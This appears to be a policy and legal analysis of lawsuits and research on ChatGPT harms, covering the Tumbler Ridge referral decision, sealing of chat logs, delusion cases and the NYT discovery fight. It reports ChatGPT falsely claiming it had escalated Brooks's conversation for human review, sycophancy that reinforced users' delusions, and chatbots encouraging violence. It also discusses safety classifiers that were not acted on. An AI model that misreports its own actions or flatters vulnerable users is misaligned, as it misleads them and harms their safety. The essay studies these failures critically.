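OpenAI's reason for a high threshold is privacy. O'Leary wrote that the company must look for signs of serious violence while protecting the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violence, and five belong to people who will attack someone. A rule that reports four of those five and 5% of the rest would send the police the names of four attackers and about 500 harmless people. A stricter rule that reports only 0.5% of the rest would cut the number of harmless people to about 50, but it might catch only two of the attackers.

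The better rule depends partly on what the police do with a name. A discreet check for guns in the house does little harm, but sending armed officers to a lonely teenager's door could do real damage. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it, and the chance to calm them down would be lost.

These are good reasons not to report everyone who writes about shootings. They are weaker in this case because about a dozen people had already read the messages, and some of them wanted to act. A referral at that stage would have further reduced only that user's privacy, without adding surveillance of hundreds of millions of others.

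OpenAI has since loosened the test. O'Leary wrote in her letter that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that a user can meet the criteria without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

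The claim about the June account is easy to make in hindsight, because whoever reapplied the criteria knew what the user went on to do. A fairer test would be to give old flagged accounts to reviewers who do not know the outcomes and count how many they refer.

The date of the change also matters. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before 10 February, Van Rootselaar qualified for referral under OpenAI's rules while she was still alive, and the company apparently did not review its recent bans. That would be a second missed opportunity, perhaps more damaging in a negligence claim than the first because it would not depend on a close judgment about a teenager's messages. Dated internal documents could quickly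 establish when the changes took effect.

### Who overruled the safety team

The September complaints go further than the press reports. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the global affairs team overruled it. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, runs global affairs, which covers public relations and public policy. A complaint by Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher at the school, alleges that Lehane, who is not a defendant, or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. Jay Edelson, who also represents the Raines, told NPR that Lehane was concerned about the political and public relations fallout.

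Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that political or public relations considerations played any role.

The denial is specific, and the allegation rests on "information and belief", so neither can be taken as established. In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon does not say who made the decision, address the claim about Altman, or deny that some staff wanted to call the police. The press accounts also refer to "some employees", while the complaints describe a recommendation from the whole team. This difference matters because leaders would have more to explain if they overruled a unanimous team of specialists than if the team was divided.

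Discovery could resolve most of this. The case file for the account should show who opened it, who escalated it and who closed it. Staff messages would show the reasons people gave at the time, and Kwon, Lehane and Altman could each have to answer questions under oath. OpenAI's motions to dismiss could still end the suits before discovery. And because the legal department helps set and apply the standards for referral, OpenAI may claim privilege over some of the most important exchanges. A business decision does not become privileged because lawyers were involved, but separating legal advice from business decisions can take months of argument over individual documents.

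British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's records cannot show whether that is true, because it depends on what officers would have done in June 2025 with a report about a teenager who had not yet committed a crime of this kind.

### Judge Corley's order

Outsiders had been trying for months to get the chats. When British Columbia announced its suit, its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). By autumn the federal court had the logs, and OpenAI and Altman asked it to keep them sealed. US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused on 3 December.

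Court filings are public by default, so OpenAI had to give specific, compelling reasons for sealing the logs, strong enough to outweigh the history of public access and the policies that favour disclosure. The plaintiffs did not have to show why the public needed them. Federal courts in California apply a milder test to papers attached to minor procedural motions, but Corley applied the stricter test and, according to The Canadian Press, found that the two defendants had not met their burden.

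OpenAI had asked for a blanket seal over all the logs. Such a request is hard to justify under a test that requires specific reasons, because a reason to hide one passage rarely applies to all the others. Corley called it "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already made many of the conversations known. That reasoning is sound, since a seal can't make widely read conversations secret again. But it has the awkward consequence that every leak weakens the case for sealing the rest, regardless of who leaked it or why.

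Several of OpenAI's other arguments relied on the interests of people who had not asked for protection. The company cited the RCMP's continuing investigation, but the RCMP had not requested sealing. It also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but only in what Corley called a "vague reference", and the province opposed the seal. Corley noted that the underlying motions had been pending for more than a month and nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. This reasoning is fair for the authorities but less convincing for private individuals. A classmate whom Van Rootselaar described to ChatGPT may not know that she appears in the logs, and so may have no reason to write to a judge in San Francisco.

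A larger question is how the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbot conversations. This 1986 American law forbids certain companies to disclose the contents of messages that they carry or store for others, and Congress wrote it with services such as e-mail in mind. An e-mail provider carries messages from one person to another, whereas a ChatGPT user writes to a system that OpenAI runs, and that system writes back. OpenAI therefore looks more like the recipient of the user's messages than their carrier, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. But OpenAI also stores the conversations for its users, much as a cloud storage company keeps their files.

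Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This leaves open the possibility that it could, and another company might argue the point better. American courts have generally held that the Act contains no exception for subpoenas in civil suits, so if it covered chatbots, people suing an AI company might struggle to get a user's chats from the company unless the user or an heir consented. The problem would be greater for a plaintiff seeking the chats of millions of strangers, as The New York Times did.

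Corley allowed only narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested. The main one covers conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. She gave the parties 14 days to confer on a narrowly tailored proposal for filing those conversations under seal.

Corley had refused to redact the sexual content because ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems were central to the case. ChatGPT's answers about weapons are surely just as central. The most likely reason to treat them differently is that a reader could use them to hurt someone, which is not true of the other passages, however distressing.

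The redaction is sensible, but it removes the evidence a safety researcher would most want. How badly a chatbot failed depends on whether it gave vague remarks or working instructions, and readers cannot tell which was redacted. The parties could reduce the loss by replacing each hidden passage with a neutral description, for instance that the user asked about a type of weapon and that ChatGPT refused, answered in general terms or answered in detail. Because OpenAI would want its failures to sound mild and the plaintiffs would want them to sound severe, independent experts could check the descriptions against the originals under a protective order.

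Corley set the release of everything else for 8 December. When The Canadian Press reported her order on the 5th, the logs were still under seal, and the public knew their contents only through two articles in Mother Jones. The first, in September, gave a vivid account of what it said were the shooter's conversations but did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying'* (2026). The second, in November, quoted several unnamed sources. It reported that Van Rootselaar had made an ammunition device, which ChatGPT called "super cute" and later helped her improve. Sharma, the outgoing attorney general, called the new details "deeply disturbing" in The Canadian Press' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

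If the account is accurate, ChatGPT itself failed, separately from any failure by the people who reviewed its users. But excerpts from unnamed sources have the same weakness as excerpts in a complaint, and Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine discloses. The dates may be the most informative detail in the full logs. Messages from before the ban would show what was available to the reviewers when they decided not to call the police. Later messages would show what the monitoring of the second account missed or let pass. The logs would not contain the reviewers' discussion.

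### How much the lawsuits added

| When (2026) | Route | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| February | The Wall Street Journal | The flag, the ban and the staff debate |
| 26 February | OpenAI's letter to Solomon | Confirmation of the human review, the second account, and the claim that OpenAI would now refer the first |
| 23 April | Altman's letter to the town | An apology for not alerting the police |
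| Late April | Complaints | The alleged category of the flag, "gun violence activity and planning" |
| 2 September | Complaints, and Kwon's reply | The claim about Lehane, the denial, and the investigators' place in the company |
| September and November | Mother Jones | Excerpts from the chats |
| 3 December | Corley's order | A date for releasing most of the logs |

The central facts came out within 16 days of the shooting, before anyone had sued. The Journal's sources supplied the first of them, and Canadian politicians extracted much of the rest. The government could summon OpenAI and credibly threaten a new law, so it got an admission faster than any court could have. Solomon and other ministers met the company on 24 February and were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The justice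 minister threatened legislation, and O'Leary's letter arrived two days after the meeting.

The lawsuits added detail, and they made OpenAI commit itself. Kwon's description of who reports to whom exists in public because a complaint alleged something else. Corley's order should also bring out a far fuller record than the press excerpts, from a court file in which both sides can challenge errors. That is a real gain over a leak. It comes almost ten months after the attack, however, and eighteen after the ban. (The suits may have contributed to the leaks too, by putting the logs into more hands, but with unnamed sources nobody outside can tell.)

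O'Leary's *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (2026) is the closest thing to an incident report in this case, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, files it as a report on the case. The letter describes what happened, what the company missed and what it would change. But OpenAI chose what to include, and no independent body checked it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, before these events, made a similar complaint to NPR about the whole field, saying that the only people who examine the safety systems are the people who profit from them.

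In March, Solomon told Altman that he wanted OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). No plaintiff in these suits could easily get such a review. The victims can seek the records of the user who shot them, but a review like Solomon's would also cover flagged users who had not yet hurt anyone, while there was still time to intervene.

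## Two delusion cases: who holds the transcript and what a second reading finds

In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the shooter's chats reached the court, but the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, had only the fragments of his chats that he had posted online when it sued OpenAI. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came through a long delusional episode with ChatGPT, still had his whole conversation and gave it to The New York Times and a former OpenAI safety researcher. Outsiders have learned far more about how ChatGPT behaved with Brooks than with Adams's son, mainly because Brooks was alive to hand over the transcript.

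### The Adams estate and the missing chats

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother in the home they shared in Greenwich, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in California that December. First County Bank, which administers the estate, is the plaintiff that joined the Raines in opposing coordination. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's paranoia for months and that Microsoft approved the model, GPT-4o, before its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

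The estate could quote some of the chats because Soelberg had shown them in YouTube videos. ChatGPT agreed with him that a printer in the house was spying on him, and that his mother and a friend had tried to drug him through his car's vents. It told him he was "100% being monitored and targeted", according to TechBriefly (2025). But the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

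Soelberg chose these excerpts himself, and a man who believes he is being watched will tend to film the answers that confirm it. If ChatGPT sometimes contradicted him, he had little reason to post that. Fox News reports that the estate alleges the chatbot never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. The videos can't prove this, because he may have left such suggestions out. They contain no talk of killing, but he may have left that out too, so they can't clear OpenAI either.

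The full history would settle both points, but the estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide it. According to Dataconomy's summary of the complaint, OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement. If that agreement was between OpenAI and Soelberg, his heirs could arguably waive it. Publicly, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments.

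In *Raine*, by contrast, OpenAI filed the teenager's transcripts to give the court the "full picture". The two positions don't directly contradict each other, because OpenAI was responding to a lawsuit in *Raine*, while the Adams estate complains of a refusal before the estate sued. Still, the Raines already had their son's chats, so OpenAI risked little by adding context. In the Adams case, OpenAI could decide whether the estate saw any more chats.

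When the estate sued, OpenAI's terms of use gave users ownership of what they typed and of the replies. But owning a text does not necessarily include a right to a copy from the company that stores it, and this account belonged to the killer, not the victim.

State law gives the user's own executor a better way to get the chats. Most American states, including Connecticut and California, have adopted a model law on dead people's digital property. An executor can usually obtain the person's stored files under this law, but needs the person's consent or a court order for the contents of private communications. Whether a ChatGPT chat counts as a communication or a file is much like the question Judge Corley faced under the Stored Communications Act. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT. Her finding does not bind state courts, but an executor could cite it. A victim's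 estate, like any other outsider, would normally have to rely on discovery.

No ruling on Soelberg's logs appears to have been published. The closest ruling is Corley's order, but it concerned public access to logs the court already had. Even under that order, some identifying information stays sealed, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026).

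### Brooks and the reports that ChatGPT never filed

In May 2025, a conversation with ChatGPT about mathematics turned into three weeks of delusion for Brooks, a 47-year-old small-business owner with no history of mental illness. They exchanged more than a million words over 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a formula of limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

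Once he realised what had happened, Brooks told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later said that the session had been marked for human review as a high-severity incident. Both claims were false. *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* explains that ChatGPT cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged one.

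Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. He found these statements so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

False statements of this kind can do damage beyond the conversation. A user who believes he has filed an incident report has less reason to file a real one, and he may take the lack of a reply as a sign that reviewers found nothing wrong.

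Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. According to Adler, the replies were mostly generic. Staff advised him on personalisation settings, such as how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and did not pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. This failure belongs under *unanswered* regardless of any argument about thresholds or classifiers, because Brooks told the company plainly that its product had harmed him. OpenAI told Fortune that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

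Brooks sued in November 2025 (Michigan Public, 2026). By then the Times and Adler had published their accounts, so the lawsuit did not bring out the transcript. It could still bring out OpenAI's own records, including any flags the monitoring system raised in May and the support team's internal notes.

### Adler's second reading

Adler published his analysis in October 2025. Besides reading the chats, he ran them through a set of classifiers that OpenAI had developed for research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on how people use ChatGPT emotionally. The classifiers use a language model to check whether a piece of text shows a particular cue. OpenAI put the code online in March 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms (2025), about two months before Brooks's episode.

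TechCrunch reported that Adler tested a sample of 200 messages. The classifiers labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. If Adler drew the sample at random, the margin of error on the first figure is about five percentage points, so a larger sample would probably have given similar results.

Unlike the Raine scores, whose source is unclear from the complaint, these come from a named tool that anyone with the transcript could run again. They show that OpenAI already had software that could detect the pattern. Adler went further, telling Fortune that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which suggests that the signal was live but nobody used it. Landymore notes that OpenAI has not said whether it uses these classifiers to monitor chats, so it may not have run them on Brooks's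 account, or it may have detected the pattern and not acted.

The test works only on a full transcript or a representative sample of it. Suppose ChatGPT agreed unconditionally in 3,000 of its 10,000 replies to a user, and he posted 100 of those 3,000 online. A classifier would flag 100% of the posted replies but only 30% of the replies in the full transcript. Running Adler's tools on Soelberg's videos would therefore mostly measure which clips he chose to post.

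A full transcript also preserves the order of events, which matters for deciding whether monitoring could have helped. The percentages for Brooks describe the whole sample, so they don't show how early a warning would have come. To find that out, someone would have to set a rule in advance (say, an alarm when eight of the last ten replies show unwavering agreement) and then go through the messages in order until the alarm went off. An alarm on the second day could have spared Brooks most of the episode, but one on the nineteenth would have done little for him.

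### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

MIT Media Lab describes a team that, lacking transcripts, simulated more than 2,000 conversations from 18 publicly reported cases as a first step. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained real transcripts for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

The researchers recruited participants through an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. Brooks helped connect them with users, and journalists referred others. The final group was 19 users with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One of the users had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

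The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for user or chatbot behaviors, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. A Google model then coded the 391,562 messages, which were too many to code by hand. For each code, the model read a message along with the three before it and scored the match from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 usually counted as a match, but the codes about harm required at least 9.

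The logs were full of flattery. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they affirmed or elevated the user or his ideas. In 37.5% the chatbot gave the user or his ideas some grand significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. After a message that expressed romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on more than twice as long on average. (This is a correlation. A user who is already attached to a chatbot may both write such messages and stay longer.)

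Two researchers then checked by hand every message that the model had coded as suicidal or violent.

| | Suicidal thoughts | Violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| User messages flagged by the model | 81 | 133 |
| Confirmed by hand | 69 (85.2%) | 82 (61.7%) |
| Chatbot discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Chatbot encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last figure. One passage gives 17%, but the introduction, the chart and the summary that Moore and colleagues put online all give a third. The 17% looks like a slip, since it matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Either way, the numbers are small, and a few users may account for many of the messages.

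This study is stronger evidence than any complaint because the researchers read whole logs, published their coding rules and reported how often the model was wrong. But it cannot show how common such episodes are. The users volunteered because they felt harmed, and the team excluded logs without evidence of delusions. The researchers also had little information on participants' diagnoses or later health.

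A transcript also cannot establish that the chatbot caused the delusion. According to Columbia Magazine, Columbia University researchers suspect that agreeable chatbots reinforce unhealthy thinking in people who are already susceptible, but say that larger studies must confirm this. Moore and colleagues are not releasing the full logs, to protect participants, so other researchers can reuse the codes and software but cannot fully check how they were applied in this study.

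### How often the same tools flag harmless chats

Adler's percentages come from a conversation already known to have gone wrong, with no comparison to how the same classifiers would score ordinary chats, such as one about planning a kitchen. The normal rate may have been high, because GPT-4o was known for agreeing with people, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update to it in April 2025 for being too flattering. If "unwavering agreement" turned up in 80% of everyone's chats, a score of 85% would mostly reflect the model's usual behavior rather than anything specific to Brooks.

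OpenAI's research with MIT did measure how often its classifiers fired in ordinary use, but the results are hard to compare with Adler's. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports rates by conversation, while Adler counted messages. For example, if a classifier wrongly fires on 2% of messages and its errors are independent, it will fire at least once in 64% of fifty-message conversations.

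Moore and colleagues' hand check, a rare measurement of false alarms, found that the model had wrongly flagged 51 messages as violent. That is a tiny number in logs of this size, but it was 38% of the model's violence flags because real expressions of violent thoughts were also rare. These logs came from people in serious trouble. Among ordinary users, real cases are even rarer, so the proportion of false flags would probably be much higher. The team warns against using its codes to separate delusional chats from others, and recommends the tool only for broad statistics or for choosing messages for people to read.

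At OpenAI's scale, even a fairly accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. The company estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which comes to 560,000 of its then 800 million users. NPR could not verify the estimate, and Adler has warned, in a post that Santa Clara University quotes, that companies tend to publish what reflects well on them. If the estimate is right, a detector that catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 504,000 people correctly and eight million wrongly each week. Only about one alarm in seventeen would be right.

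Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Adler suggests gently nudging users to end a long session and start a fresh chat. Eight million unnecessary nudges would annoy people but do little harm, whereas sending eight million conversations to human reviewers every week would be unworkable and a serious invasion of privacy. A retrospective test that reports only how many bad cases a tool would have caught doesn't address which response to use.

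Outsiders could do part of the missing work now by running Adler's classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users agreed to share them, to get a rough normal rate. OpenAI has used about 100,000 WildChat conversations to test newer models. It had the models write a new final reply to each conversation, then compared the rate of bad behaviour with the rate in its private traffic. The company cautions that older public chats may not bring out the same failures as current use. The chats also include no record of what happened to the users, so a researcher could not easily tell a false alarm from a real one.

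Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, and to include borderline cases in which a worrying pattern led to no reported harm. Users in these borderline cases have no injury to sue over and no reason to join a support group, so their chats rarely reach researchers by either route. These chats would also show how often a pattern like the one in Brooks's chats ends harmlessly.

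## The New York Times v. OpenAI: keeping and handing over millions of chats

Moore and colleagues recruited for months and ended up with 19 people willing to share their conversations. In a copyright case, lawyers for The New York Times and other publishers got 20 million conversations from OpenAI without asking any of the people who had written them. Nobody in the case claims that a chatbot drove anyone to violence or suicide.

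The difference comes from what each plaintiff has to prove. A family suing over a death wants one user's log and knows whose it is. The publishers claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT repeats those articles to users or fetches them from the web to answer questions. They can't know which users received the copies. OpenAI has called such repetition "a rare bug", so the two sides also dispute how often it happens, and settling that requires a large number of chats from people who have no part in the case.

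### An order to keep what users deleted

The Times sued on 27 December 2023 and wrote to OpenAI four weeks later, reminding it to preserve ChatGPT's output. OpenAI kept deleting chats. In January 2025 the publishers asked for a court order, and OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to identify the conversations that referred to their work. The court therefore had to choose between making OpenAI keep every chat and relying on whichever chats weren't deleted.

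On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". In her order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), she noted that OpenAI still had not told her whether it had taken steps to keep the chats that users had asked it to delete. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the order covered temporary chats and the output OpenAI sold to other businesses, which the company had previously kept for 30 days.

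In a letter the next day, OpenAI objected that the order would force it to break legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang declined to narrow the order. At a hearing on 27 May she repeated that users' data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

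OpenAI then appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, and lost in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some users surely do, but the order applied equally to people who delete conversations about an illness or a marriage, most of whom have other reasons.

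In October, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September 2025, though OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside. During the four and a half months that the duty lasted, an order made for newspapers may also have protected evidence that nobody had yet requested. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account in June 2025, and Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother that August. If OpenAI obeyed the order, anything either of them deleted that summer should still exist, but the publishers say OpenAI did not obey it.

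### From 1.4 billion chats to 20 million

Meanwhile the two sides argued over how many chats OpenAI should hand over. Several sets of logs figure in the dispute.

| Conversations | What they are | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | The publishers' first demand, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI resisted, and the talks moved to a smaller sample |
| 120 million | A sample from December 2022 to November 2024 | OpenAI objected to the cost |
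| 20 million | The smaller sample OpenAI proposed | OpenAI handed it over in December 2025, and again in January 2026 with fewer redactions |
| 78 million and 10 million | Sets OpenAI had compiled for its own use | Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs in March 2026 |

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the 20 million are at most about a thousandth of the total. The publishers accepted this sample as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and offered to search it for the publishers using n-gram matching, which finds relevant chats by looking for runs of consecutive words that also occur in the publishers' articles. In a letter of 14 November 2025, OpenAI told Wang that it had made this proposal weeks before.

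On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, warning that anyone who sued an AI company could now demand tens of millions of conversations. It argued that courts do not let people suing Google dig through the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users (quoted in Willison, 2025). The publishers replied on 12 November that the privacy concern was "a pretext". Wang upheld her order on 2 December. She found that OpenAI had not shown how users were at risk once it had removed identifying details and a protective order covered the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

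OpenAI probably made its best point in its objection of 24 November, when it wrote that the publishers had conceded more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims about copied output. That leaves fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million chats. To find them, the publishers' lawyers and experts would gain access to the rest, which might include people's medical worries and quarrels with their employers.

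The remaining 99.99% of chats are still useful as evidence. The total is needed to work out how common copying is, since 2,000 chats with copied text could come from a sample of 20 million or 20,000. OpenAI's main defence, fair use, permits some unlicensed copying and depends partly on whether the copies replace the originals in the market. Chats in which people plan dinners or debug software would tend to help OpenAI on that question. If only OpenAI ran the search, the publishers would have to trust its choice of search terms and would never see a close paraphrase that shared no long run of words with the article.

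Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", the lenient test that a district judge applies to a magistrate judge's discovery rulings. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped telephone calls. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than the people in that case, because they had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

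The contrast with wiretaps is fair, since a person on a tapped line doesn't know anyone else is listening. But the argument relies heavily on the word "voluntarily", and nobody can use the service without disclosing what they type. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for e-mail or social media posts, yet nearly half had discussed health with a chatbot.

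### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked Wang to punish OpenAI for its conduct throughout the two years of discovery. Their motion is one side's account, and the public copy has many key passages blacked out.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept destroying evidence. They say it deleted billions of consumer chats after the Times sued, destroyed nearly all the logs of its business interface, compressed logs at least 24 times in a way that made them unsearchable, and took no steps to comply with the May 2025 order. By the time OpenAI delivered the 20 million chats, more than a million of those selected were gone, and it had replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

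The publishers describe each group of substitutions as 5% of the sample and the total as 10%, but 731,402 is less than 4% of 20 million. They also say the deletions happened while the preservation order was in force. The order's forward-looking part lapsed on 26 September, so a deletion after that date would be a violation only if it breached another duty, most obviously the general duty to keep evidence that an opponent has already requested.

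Replacing even a few deleted chats with surviving ones can bias a sample, because people don't delete at random. Suppose users deleted 5% of the selected chats, and copied articles were ten times as common in the deleted chats as in the rest. If the rate in the surviving chats is 1 in 10,000, the true rate is 1.45 in 10,000, and the refilled sample would understate it by almost a third. A count of suicidal or violent conversations would also be too low if users were more likely to delete those.

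The publishers also allege that OpenAI already had a large collection of chats and tools to search it. OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, swore in May 2025 that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would need to design one. Wang later found that he had come badly prepared to a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath, and ordered a second one. The publishers say that at the second deposition, in April 2026, he acknowledged that an internal effort called Project Giraffe had compiled 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, along with tools for searching them, by June 2023, before any of the lawsuits. The project began in 2022 and led to a filter that blocks the repetition of copyrighted text.

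If that is right, OpenAI had studied the copying and acted on it, but hadn't told the publishers or the public what it found. In the terms used for the injury cases, the problem was *unreported* rather than *unanswered*. Redactions cover most of what the tests measured, so an outsider can't tell whether they would support the phrase "a rare bug".

OpenAI's statements may still have been literally true. Searching 88 million conversations that have already been decompressed and cleaned differs from searching tens of billions in compressed storage, and the smaller sets make up less than 1% of the whole. OpenAI told the court that the 78 million came from the same pool as the 20 million, and that Giraffe addressed a different question from the publishers'. In May 2026 it said that the set had been available since April 2025 on a computer the publishers could inspect. The publishers reply that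 this "makes no sense", because OpenAI had spent months opposing the set's production. The more serious charge is that technically accurate answers can still mislead a judge who is deciding whether 20 million chats are the most she can reasonably demand.

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions applied by an AI tool. Wang calculated at a hearing that this was over a thousand per conversation, and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a cleaner version on 22 January 2026, about a week before fact discovery closed. The publishers say that even this version hides some of their own names and web addresses, which makes it hard to search for their articles.

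The publishers want Wang to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million chats, treat it as established that ChatGPT copied their work substantially and systematically, tell the jury so, and award costs. Under the federal rules, she can impose much of this on a party that disobeyed an order, even without bad faith. She could let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to OpenAI only if she found that OpenAI meant to deprive the publishers of them.

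OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called the practices at issue routine for heavily contested cases.

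The court does not appear to have published a ruling on the July motion. In March, Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in the order on the 88 million logs, which Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were still waiting for Stein to decide whether the case needs a trial.

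### What de-identification removes and leaves

De-identification usually means deleting or masking names, email addresses, telephone numbers and similar details. OpenAI did this to the 20 million chats and restricted copying and printing, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

Removing identifiers from a chat still leaves the story the user told. A user might write that she is a midwife, that her town has one bridge, and that her brother has just gone to prison. None of these facts identifies her on its own. But if each is true of one person in 700 and they are independent, all three are true of only about one person in 343 million, roughly the population of the United States.

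In its December 2025 objection, OpenAI cited the law professor Paul Ohm's *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), the standard account of how such schemes fail. One of Ohm's examples is awkward for the plaintiffs because it involves New York Times reporters. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and the reporters soon traced one number to a widow in Georgia.

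The comparison with AOL is imperfect because AOL put its file on the open internet, whereas the publishers' lawyers and experts face penalties if they try to identify anyone or pass the chats on. AOL also grouped each person's searches under one number. If the ChatGPT sample consists of single conversations with nothing to link them, a reader has much less information for identifying a user.

The changes that make a chat safer to share also make it less useful for studying harm. The danger to Adam Raine became clear over seven months, and unlinking his conversations would break up that history. A filter that masks ages and dates might hide that a user was 16, or that he wrote at three in the morning. The December version of the sample shows how far redaction can go. A filter can also remove too much from some passages while missing a distinctive detail in others.

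### Users without a voice, and European law

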